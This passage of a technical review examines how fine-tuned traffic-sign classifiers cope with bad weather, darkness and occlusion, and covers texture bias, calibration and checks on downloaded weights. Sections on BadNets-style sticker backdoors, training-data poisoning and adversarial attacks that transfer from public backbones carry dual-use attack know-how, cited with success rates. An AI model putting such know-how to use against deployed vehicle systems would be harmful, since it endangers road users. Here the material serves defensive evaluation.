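A classifier can also fail on a familiar sign in its own country if the picture is poor. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists changing light, reflections, partly hidden or dirty signs and dirty sensors among the conditions that automated cars have to handle. Some of the automated systems in use in Germany in early 2022 avoided much of the difficulty because they took over only at low speed on motorways and in good weather.

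A GTSRB score is a poor guide to performance in these conditions. The German drives all took place in daylight and outside midwinter, so the test images include no night scenes and probably little or no snow. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018), a report on a student competition, states that existing sign datasets cover few difficult conditions and record little about them. Some GTSRB images may show rain, but a developer would have to label the weather before calculating a separate score for rain.

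### What each condition does to the image

Darkness lowers the pixel values and makes the camera's random noise more noticeable. A simple model is

x' = kx + n

where x is a pixel's value in good light, k is a number between 0 and 1, and n is the noise. Software can undo k by dividing each image by its own overall brightness, but this magnifies the noise as well. The usual ImageNet normalisation does not undo k, because it treats every image alike.

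Real night scenes are more complicated because road signs reflect headlights back towards the car. A sign can be glaringly bright against a black background, or almost invisible if its reflective surface has worn out.

Too much light destroys detail that software cannot recover. A camera has a maximum pixel value and records anything brighter as the same white. The over-exposed right-of-way sign in the 2011 competition lost most of its yellow centre this way.

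Fog mixes the light from the sign with grey light from the air:

x' = tx + (1 − t)A

Here A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the fraction of the sign's light that gets through, which falls with distance. If t is 0.25, the difference in brightness between a white area at 0.9 and a black digit at 0.1 shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which obscures the thin gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 more than it obscures the outline of a sign. Distance also removes detail. In the worldwide test by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored about five points lower on very small crops than on ordinary ones.

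Leaves, stickers, dirt and snow completely hide parts of a sign. They also add edges, and the network's filters respond to these as they would to parts of a pictogram.

### Twelve conditions at five strengths

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used visual-effects software to add the bad conditions to video of Belgian roads, so that they could measure these effects separately. They simulated rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkness, over-exposure, two kinds of blur, a dirty lens, loss of colour, sensor noise and errors in video compression, each at five levels. They did much the same with scenes from a game engine. The dataset has 2.2 million cropped images of 14 types of sign.

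The team trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clear Belgian images and tested them on 3,334 images for each condition and level. Training and test images came from different video sequences. One classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers, and the others used older methods. None was a large network pretrained on ImageNet, so the results are a better guide to which conditions are difficult than to how a retrained ResNet would score.

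Compression errors did the most harm, lowering every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% at the mildest level and at least 46% at the most severe. Severe blur and over-exposure lowered accuracy by at least 27%. These conditions destroy details or move them to the wrong place. Rain did most of its damage at the mildest level, because even light simulated rain covered parts of the signs. More dirt on the lens often made no difference, because the new spots did not always fall on a sign.

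Darkness, surprisingly, cost only a few percent at most. Temel and colleagues attribute this to their preprocessing, which divided each image by its overall magnitude. If darkening multiplies every pixel by k, this division cancels it:

kx / ‖kx‖ = x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The classifiers therefore received nearly the same input as in daylight. A real night image, with a bright sign and a black background, would not cancel out so neatly.

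### Training on dark signs and testing on bright ones

GTSRB contains both dark and bright images. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) used its ten largest classes to test how a change in lighting affects accuracy, training a small network on the dark images and testing it on the bright ones. With ordinary training, the network classified only around 50% of the bright images correctly.

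That figure depends on the details of the experiment. A summary table in the same thesis gives 65.0% for a shift from dark to bright GTSRB images. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, reports 40.3%. Its dark images had an average pixel value below 40 out of 255, and its bright ones above 170. A similar test that split the images by contrast instead of brightness gave 44.5%.

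GTSRB has no night scenes, so the dark images that Robey describes as taken at night must show signs in shade, against the light or under a dark sky. An ordinary daytime change in lighting therefore caused errors on roughly half of the signs.

The experiment is harsher than normal use because the classifier trained only on the darkest images, whereas a GTSRB classifier usually trains on dark, medium and bright images together. This also left fewer signs to train on, which may account for some of the errors. The network had only two convolutional layers and no reported pretraining. The result is still relevant to night driving, where even a classifier trained on all of GTSRB would have to classify signs in light outside the range of its training images.

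The 2020 paper also tested the same small design on CURE-TSR. After training on bright images, the network scored 47.6% on dark ones, although darkness had hardly affected Temel and colleagues' classifiers. The different preprocessing may explain much of this discrepancy, but the two teams may also have chosen their bright and dark images differently. After training on clear images, the network scored 52.0% in simulated snow, 57.2% in haze and 62.6% in rain.

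### Searching for the change that causes a mistake

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) is a study by the Federal Office for Information Security and LatticeFlow, a Swiss company. It compared an ImageNet-pretrained Inception-v3 network, fine-tuned on GTSRB, with a smaller network of similar design trained from scratch. The fine-tuned network reached 99.0% on GTSRB, and the smaller one reached 97.4%.

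For each test image the network classified correctly, the team searched for a change, within set limits, that would make the network misclassify it. The robustness score is the percentage of these images that the network still classified correctly under every permitted change.

| Change to the image | Pretrained (%) | From scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Rotation | 99.5 | 97.6 |
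| Random noise | 98.8 | 95.5 |
| Scaling | 96.9 | 89.0 |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 96.8 | 61.3 |
| Brightness of the whole image | 96.6 | 93.9 |
| Uneven brightness | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| One sticker on the sign | 27.2 | 33.8 |
| Tiny changes to all pixels | 2.1 | 53.5 |

The last row mainly concerns deliberate tampering, while the brightness rows are more relevant to ordinary driving. Lightening or darkening the whole picture rarely caused an error. But lightening some parts and darkening others, as sunlight through trees does to a real sign, caused errors in nearly half of the images, even with the pretrained network.

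These scores measure worst-case performance, not accuracy on typical images. The sticker score of 27.2% means that at least one combination of position, size and angle fooled the network on about 73% of the images. A sticker on a real sign has only one position, which may be harmless. The scores are useful for finding weaknesses, but they do not measure how often a car would encounter them.

Testing each condition separately can overstate how well a classifier copes with several at once, such as darkness and rain. In one example, the robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the image and 93.0% for scaling it, but 85.5% for both together. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the combined score would be about 88% (0.947 × 0.930), so shifting and scaling made each other's effects worse. Rotation and blur scored 96.1% and 96.9% separately and 93.5% together, about what independence predicts.

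Berghoff and colleagues also looked for patterns in the failures and found that, for the priority-road sign, the network trained from scratch had trouble with direct sunlight, very low brightness, covered signs and backgrounds similar to the sign. They trained both networks with very limited resources and expect networks in production cars to be more robust.

### Training on degraded images

Both networks in the study coped well with rotation, scaling and changes in overall brightness, but badly with stickers and uneven light. Berghoff and colleagues think this is partly because they randomly cropped, rotated and slightly recoloured the training images but did not add stickers or uneven light. An obvious remedy is to add both to the training images.

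On CURE-TSR, the effect of adding degraded images to the training set depended on which images were added. Temel and colleagues first added 3,080 degraded copies of 280 clear pictures that were already in the set, and average accuracy under bad conditions fell by 0.45%. They then tried 3,080 degraded images from the game engine, all different pictures. This raised the average for all seven classifiers, by 2.2% for the small convolutional network. The computer-generated images also added new angles and lighting, so the gain did not come only from the simulated weather. The small network improved most in snow (4.3%) and got worse with lens blur (−1.8%).

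*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* describes a more elaborate remedy, which trains a second network to imitate the condition. This network, G, turns an image x into a version of the same sign with different light or weather, and a list of numbers δ controls the change. It learns from two unlabelled sets of pictures, such as dark ones and bright ones. The classifier then trains on difficult versions of each labelled image. Its aim is to minimise the average over the training images of

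max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), c)

where c is the correct class. One variant tries ten random choices of δ and trains on those with the highest loss, while another searches for a difficult δ with gradients. On the shift from dark to bright GTSRB images, the first raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.4% and the second to 64.8%. Both are large gains, but even the better version still misread a third of the signs.

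The method can also help when a developer has examples of mild weather but none of severe weather. In the next experiment, ordinary training used labelled CURE-TSR images, some undegraded and some degraded at level 2. The new method used labels only for the undegraded images and learned G from unlabelled images of both kinds. The table shows accuracy at level 5, the most severe.

| Condition | Ordinary training (%) | Training with G (%) |
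|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 70.1 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 74.8 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 89.4 |

Mild examples were not enough with ordinary training, so a developer who adds light snow to the training set should still test the classifier on heavy snow.

### Covered speed limit signs

*Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* (Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman, 2024) reports the most detailed test of augmentation on pretrained networks. The researchers retrained AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet to recognise 11 German speed signs, including the sign for no limit. They replaced each network's classification layer and retrained the network twice, once on 845 ordinary images and once on 5,786 images in which another picture partly covered the sign.

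They used ten covering pictures and seven bands of coverage, from 1–10% to 61–70%. To cover a fraction R of the rectangle around the sign, the software scales the picture to √R of the rectangle's width and height, so for R = 0.64 it scales the picture to 80% of each. The software then rotates the picture at random and places it within the rectangle. Speed signs are round, so part of the picture may cover only the background in the rectangle's corners.

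Training on covered signs helped most when the test signs were heavily covered. GoogLeNet gained 17% in the highest coverage band and lost about 2% in the lowest. At 11–20% coverage, it began to outperform the version trained on ordinary images, while ResNet50 did so only at 41–50%. AlexNet and VGG19 lost around 15% on lightly covered signs, which is a serious drawback because most signs on the road are not covered.

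The paper does not state whether the 17% is in percentage points or is a relative gain. It refers to a "performance difference" between the two versions, which suggests percentage points. A rise of 17 points from 50% would give 67%, whereas a relative gain of 17% would give 58.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the covering. The covered set was nearly seven times as large as the ordinary one and had a different mix of classes. Signs for 40 made up 1.8% of the ordinary training images (15 of 845) but 15.7% of the covered ones (910 of 5,786). More images and better coverage of rare classes could both have raised accuracy. A fairer comparison would train the other version on 5,786 uncovered images with the same class mix, varied in some other way.

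The software used the same procedure to make the covered training images and the test images, apparently with the same ten covering pictures, so the networks may have learned to ignore those particular pictures. Dineley and colleagues worry that a network could use the type of obstruction as a clue to the class, and recommend a greater variety of obstructions. A test on signs covered by real graffiti or branches would show whether the gain carries over.

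No network exceeded 90% in any band. The team suspects that the signs were too small, because many images were whole dashboard-camera frames in which the sign filled only a few pixels. Cropping the signs first, as GTSRB does, might have raised all the scores.

### Does pretraining itself help?

All four Liverpool networks were pretrained, so the study measures the effect of the training images but not of pretraining. The German study compared a pretrained network with one trained from scratch, using the same augmentation for both. The pretrained network was more robust to seven of the nine changes in the table, including both kinds of brightness change, but less robust to stickers.

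Augmentation cannot explain those differences, but pretraining may not be the cause either. The pretrained network was larger and took images of 299 by 299 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the other. Shrinking larger crops to 32 by 32 pixels removes detail before the network processes them. Berghoff and colleagues adjusted their tests for resolution, but still name resolution and network structure as partial explanations.

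The general argument for pretraining comes from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They accepted the finding by He and colleagues that training from scratch can match the accuracy of pretraining, but argued in response that pretraining has other benefits. To show this, they pretrained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs.

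One experiment tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with small pixel changes chosen by an attacker to cause errors. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 45.8% accuracy under attack. Pretraining that also included attacks raised this to 57.4%, with almost no change in accuracy on normal images. Pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, so a developer who downloads ordinary ImageNet weights should not expect this gain.

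In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Averaged over all levels of wrong labels, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 28.7% for networks trained from scratch and 15.9% for pretrained ones. A network that trains for a long time eventually memorises the wrong labels, but a pretrained one needs only a few passes over the data, so its training can stop earlier. This could help with badly labelled sign collections, but it has little to do with fog. They also studied rare classes and the networks' confidence, but they list no test of blur, weather or darkness among their main experiments.

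*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) comes closer to the question by testing fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and other faults at five strengths. With one pretrained vision transformer and a method that averages weights, accuracy on these images ranged from 53.6% to 56.9%, depending on the pictures used for fine-tuning. None of the pictures were cropped traffic signs. The paper's main conclusion, stated in its title, fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can distort useful pretrained features.

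For signs, the evidence that ImageNet weights help in poor conditions comes from one comparison between two rather different networks. There is more evidence that augmentation helps, although its gains vary widely with the condition and the network. A researcher could separate the two effects by training one network design with and without ImageNet weights, and each of those with and without degraded images. All four versions should have the same input size and about the same accuracy on clear signs, so that a better score in fog reflects robustness rather than a better classifier overall.

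### How well do simulated conditions predict real ones?

Most of these results come from simulated conditions, because software can add the same rain to every sign and vary its strength. Photographs taken in real rain usually differ from dry ones in place, time and traffic as well, so a difference in accuracy may have several causes.

Some evidence suggests that real and artificial changes have something in common. In one experiment in the 2020 paper, the network G learned from real GTSRB images how to change brightness and was then used to help train a classifier on CURE-TSR. Accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. Sielemann and colleagues' success in training on rendered signs and testing on real ones also suggests this, but their real test images were GTSRB's daytime photographs.

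Other results may depend on how the software simulates each condition. In the CURE-TSR experiment with game-engine images, accuracy in haze improved by 2.2% on average, although the added images included no haze. Temel and colleagues explain that their simulated haze combines smoothing, over-exposure and changes in brightness and contrast, and that the added images contained similar effects. Accuracy in real fog might not improve in the same way.

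The ranking of conditions is uncertain too. Level 5 blur and level 5 snow are the strongest settings the team chose, and they may not be equally common or severe on the road. Compression errors ranked worst, but they matter mainly where a system transmits compressed video, as in remote driving. Simulated snow falling in front of a sign also differs from wet snow that sticks to the sign and hides the number.

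These studies do not measure how well a classifier's score in simulated snow predicts its score in real snow. Maletzky and colleagues mention IceVisionSet, a set of Russian traffic scenes recorded entirely in winter, which may be suitable for such a test. Researchers could train several classifiers on Russian signs photographed in other seasons, then test them on those signs with simulated snow and on the same classes in IceVisionSet. If the classifiers ranked in the same order on both tests, developers could use simulated snow to choose between them. To estimate the actual error rate in winter, the simulated and real scores would also have to be close.

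## What faults can it inherit from the pretrained network?

Some of a retrained classifier's faults come from the pretrained weights. These weights encode responses that have nothing to do with traffic signs, and retraining on a small set of signs may leave those responses in place.

Training changes only the parts of a network that respond to the training images. If a feature is zero in every training image, the head weights attached to it keep their starting values. If the rectifier sets a filter's output to zero in every training image, the filter's own weights don't change either, apart from any penalty that shrinks all weights. The filter may then respond for the first time when the network is used on the road. Freezing the backbone preserves every filter, whether or not it responds to signs.

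### Texture or shape?

The best-known inherited fault is a preference for texture over shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested for it with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they named the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the figure was 22.1%. The team then trained the same design on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the figure rose to 81%. The preference therefore came largely from the training images, and a network that starts from ordinary ImageNet weights would have it too.

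Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting also filled the background with the second object's texture, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the team cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so better training removes much of this weakness.

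The reply came in July 2026. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. They measured the damage separately as

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

where J compares how far apart the classes are with how spread out each class is, using fixed features that do not come from any of the tested networks. At similar levels of damage, all five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorted shapes, which again suggests that they rely more on texture. The result depends on the two distortions the team chose. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds fault with both the original test and the alternatives to it, so the dispute is still open.

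Texture bias probably matters less for signs than for animals. Signs have flat, uniform colours, and a 30 sign has the same surface as an 80 sign, so a network cannot separate the classes by texture, even if it relied heavily on texture before. Full fine-tuning should make it rely more on digits, arrows and outlines. A frozen backbone cannot adapt this way, which may be one reason it does so badly on signs. However, none of these three experiments used traffic signs.

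In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered images of 82 German sign classes and estimated how much each region of an image contributed to the network's answer. With one method, about two thirds of the supporting evidence fell on the sign itself for ConvNeXt-Small, and nearly three quarters for ResNet-50. The rest came from outside the sign. This may not be a fault, because the network probably uses the area around a sign to make out its outline. When the team trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs alone, which all have the same outline, the share on the sign rose from 58% to 66%.

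Some of the networks' attention to the background came from the scenery, since it was slightly higher when the training images placed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning on a country road. Moving the signs to random surroundings then lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. The study did not compare pretrained networks with networks that weren't pretrained, so it cannot show whether any of this comes from ImageNet.

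### Behaviour that someone planted

A person who trains a network can also deliberately give it a hidden rule, called a backdoor. The network works normally until a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the image.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in a network that detected American traffic signs and classified them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The triggers were small stickers, such as a yellow square. Average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean network's, but the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. The team also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

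They then acted as a customer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean images in five categories. The table shows the accuracy on Swedish signs.

| Source of the weights | Without trigger (%) | With trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Tampered network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
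| Tampered network, backdoor strengthened 20-fold | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Tampered network, backdoor strengthened 100-fold | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered the tampered network's accuracy by 13.3 points. It also lowered the untampered network's accuracy by 2.5 points, since a sticker covers part of the sign, so about 11 points are due to the backdoor. The paper's summary gives a drop of 25%, which matches the difference between the tampered network with the backdoor strengthened 20-fold and the untampered network on the same stickered signs. The ordinary test score would not have warned a customer, because the tampered network without strengthening was more accurate on clean Swedish signs than the untampered one. Strengthening the backdoor makes it more harmful but also easier to notice, because accuracy on clean signs falls.

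Gu and colleagues found groups of units in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, and freezing that layer preserved them. Because the clean Swedish images did not activate these units, training probably left the new layers' weights for them close to their random starting values. This would explain why the trigger caused scattered errors in the Swedish network rather than one particular wrong answer.

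Full fine-tuning could weaken a backdoor, because it changes the earlier filters that the trigger units depend on. Gu and colleagues did not test this. They also started from a network trained on signs, a task closer to the new one than ImageNet classification is, and their networks were far less accurate than current ones. The experiment shows that a planted fault can survive retraining, but not how often one would survive in a fully fine-tuned ImageNet network.

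### What the defences achieve

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested seven kinds of backdoor in GTSRB classifiers. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on an average of 91% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images averaged 96.9%. The paper's defence adds a side branch that learns the backdoor, so that the main network learns only the signs.

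*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes another approach, which trains only on a selected part of the data. On GTSRB it stopped every backdoor tested and kept accuracy high. Earlier defences lowered accuracy by up to 7% and failed to stop at least one backdoor. Both methods protect a developer who trains on suspect images. They are less useful to someone who receives finished weights, because any backdoor is already in them.

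*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method for repairing tampered detectors by training them further on a small amount of clean data. On the traffic-sign dataset MTSD, the backdoor's median success rate after repair was 3.7% with 5% clean data and 10.8% with 1.25%. These are large improvements, but a trigger that still works one time in ten is a serious problem on a stop sign, and the worst cases are higher than these medians.

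*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that existing defences often fail on other types of trigger, especially with large datasets, and that only three of the defences it examined came close to zero. A defence that worked on one trigger may therefore not have removed another.

### Tampered training images

Clean pretrained weights do not protect a network if the sign images used to retrain it are poisoned. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a form of poisoning that adds a faint pattern to each training image. The network learns the pattern instead of the sign, so it does well in training and fails on normal photographs. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean GTSRB images fell from 99.90% to 10.6%, or to 52.1% with a weaker pattern that people can barely see.

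This kind of poisoning is easier to deal with than a backdoor, because any clean set of test images exposes it and the attacker must control almost all the training data. When 5% of the training images were clean, accuracy recovered to above 90%. Converting the images to greyscale before training restored accuracy to 99.86% against the weak pattern. The strong pattern also required colour changes and inverted images, which brought accuracy to 96.05%.

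Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise poisoned images, and it was right more than 99% of the time. But they trained it on examples of the same attack, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of tampering.

### Small deliberate changes

A third fault is that slight changes to a picture, often invisible, can make the network give a wrong answer. Someone who can calculate how the network responds to each pixel can find these changes without tampering with the weights or the training data. In Berghoff and colleagues' study, resistance to such changes was the only test on which the pretrained network did far worse than the one trained from scratch, though the two networks also differed in size and input resolution.

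Training from scratch does not make a network immune to adversarial attacks. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) trained a small network from scratch on American LISA signs. Under the stronger of their two attacks, its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 12.4% at the smallest limit on image changes, and to 5.2% when they doubled that limit. However, they assumed that the attacker had full access to the network.

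An attacker who cannot get hold of a carmaker's classifier may still be able to download the pretrained network it started from. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that altered images made with a source network fooled networks fine-tuned from it more often than independently trained ones. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale, with 352 retrained networks and about 20,000 comparisons. Knowing only the public backbone was more useful to an attacker than repeatedly querying the finished classifier, and nearly as useful as having full access to it. Keeping the retrained weights secret therefore gives limited protection when the backbone is public.

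Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) report current figures for traffic signs in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. They took public ResNet-18 backbones from 11 pretraining methods and altered the test images using knowledge of the pretraining but not of the sign task, changing no colour value by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table shows average accuracy on GTSRB.

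| Classifier | Ordinary images (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone pretrained on ImageNet | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| Same, with the team's defence | 94.3 | 70.1 |
| Backbone pretrained on CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 17.2 |
| Same, with a defence prepared on CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.3 | 55.0 |

The defence combines three backbones. The team hardened two of them by training them on altered images, while the third learned only from unaltered ones. Much of the gain on ordinary images probably comes from the third backbone, which had been trained on signs in the second row. The undefended score of 70.1% is typical of a frozen ImageNet backbone, so a fully fine-tuned network might behave differently.

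The last row is encouraging for developers who want a ready-made robust backbone, because hardening on everyday pictures still helped with signs. It helped less than hardening on signs did, and even in the best result in the table, three in ten altered signs were misclassified. Hardening also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier method that raised accuracy on altered images from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 82.0% to 68.7%.

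Lei et al. and Tadessa et al. both altered digital images, not physical signs. An attacker would have to either reproduce the changes on a real sign, where distance, angle and light would interfere with them, or get into the car's software between the camera and the classifier. The sticky note on the stop sign required neither, so a backdoor is the more practical threat wherever someone has planted one.

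### Checks on downloaded weights

The easiest check is to confirm where the file came from. Publishers often list a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no checksum in a popular collection of pretrained networks. One well-known network did not match its listed checksum, probably because someone had updated the file but not the checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommend trusted sources, secure downloads and digital signatures. A correct checksum proves only that the file is the one the publisher listed, and an honest publisher may have started from someone else's tampered weights.

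The buyer should then measure the network's accuracy on ImageNet and compare it with the published figure. A mismatch can reveal a damaged file, incorrect image preparation or a crudely strengthened backdoor, but this check will miss a carefully made one.

Finding a backdoor requires comparing two networks retrained on the same signs, one starting from the downloaded weights and the other from random weights or weights from another source. The buyer can then test both on signs with a variety of stickers. In the Swedish experiment, this would have shown a loss of 13.3 percentage points in accuracy for the backdoored network and 2.5 for the other. The test works only if one of the stickers resembles the trigger, so a clean result is weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

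The buyer can also look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest finding units in the network that are never active on ordinary validation images. The buyer can switch these units off and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the classifier does not need them, and removing them may also remove a backdoor. A sensible further step is to fine-tune every layer on signs the buyer has photographed or checked, and then repeat the sticker test.

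The method Burgert and colleagues used makes it easy to test whether a retrained network relies on texture. A buyer can smooth the test signs with a filter that keeps edges sharp, then compare how much accuracy the retrained network loses with how much a network trained from scratch loses. Ordinary blur would be a poor substitute because it also makes the digits on the signs harder to read.

To test the classifier against deliberate changes, the buyer can ask a security tester to measure its accuracy twice under the same stated limit on those changes, once with full access to the retrained classifier and once with only the public backbone. If the two scores are close, an attacker who downloads the backbone is nearly as dangerous as one who has stolen the classifier, and the buyer should consider a hardened backbone or one that is not public.

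## Does it know when it is likely to be wrong?

The tampered network classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure was the softmax probability of its answer, which is what developers usually mean by a classifier's confidence. If mistakes reliably came with low confidence, a car could ignore low-confidence answers. Whether they do depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated classifier gets about 80 right.

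### Why softmax scores tend to be too high

The softmax formula does not ensure that its probabilities match the share of correct answers. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 raises that probability to 0.98 without changing the answer.

Training tends to enlarge a network's scores even after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, because larger scores still lower the loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, and it never quite reaches zero. The larger scores also inflate the network's confidence in the wrong answers it gives on new images.

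Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks were more overconfident when they were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation, or had only a weak penalty on large weights. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the average loss on the test images rose. A developer who chooses training settings by accuracy alone may therefore end up with a more overconfident network.

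### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a classifier gives these answers on 1,000 test images, sorted into three bins.

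| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 900 | 0.99 | 882 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Below 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.021. The two lower confidence bins contain a tenth of the images but account for more than half of the ECE. The top bin looks well calibrated but contains 18 of the 62 mistakes.

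A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the example is right 93.8% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 93.8%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues make the same criticism in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019).

Expected calibration error (ECE) is nearly uninformative on the ordinary GTSRB test. If a classifier is right 99.5% of the time and overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed 0.5 percentage points. ECE is more useful on harder images, where confidence and accuracy can differ more.

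### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_C / T)]

With raw scores of 6, 3 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest average loss on labelled validation images, which takes less than a second on most computers.

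Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested temperature scaling on two ResNet-50 networks that they had pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.2% to 1.9% on photographs of 200 bird species, and from 4.3% to 2.4% on Stanford Cars. A more flexible correction, which replaces each class's score with a weighted sum of all the scores, raised the ECE on birds to 21.1%. It has tens of thousands of parameters for 200 classes and overfitted the 2,897 validation images. For 43 sign classes it would have 1,892 parameters, which is still a lot for a small validation set.

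### Why the correction can fail on degraded images

The temperature, T, is the same for every image. Suppose it is set so that answers with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time in clear weather. In fog, the network may produce equally high scores for signs it gets right only 60% of the time, and dividing those scores by the same T still gives 90% confidence. A higher T could correct the confidence on foggy images, but it would make the classifier underconfident on clear ones.

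Ovadia and colleagues measured this effect with 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, each at five strengths. They used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and set the temperature using undistorted images. The table shows the ECE (in %) for the median distortion and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
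|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but left large errors under the worse distortions. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The committee that won the 2011 sign competition was a group of this kind. Networks retrained from the same ImageNet weights may make more similar mistakes than networks with different random starting weights, so averaging them could help less.

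Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on traffic signs in *From Snow to Rain*. They trained a small network on clear CURE-TSR images, with no reported pretraining, and tested it in simulated snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, the network was right 57.9% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 30%. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, the network's average confidence was close to 90%.

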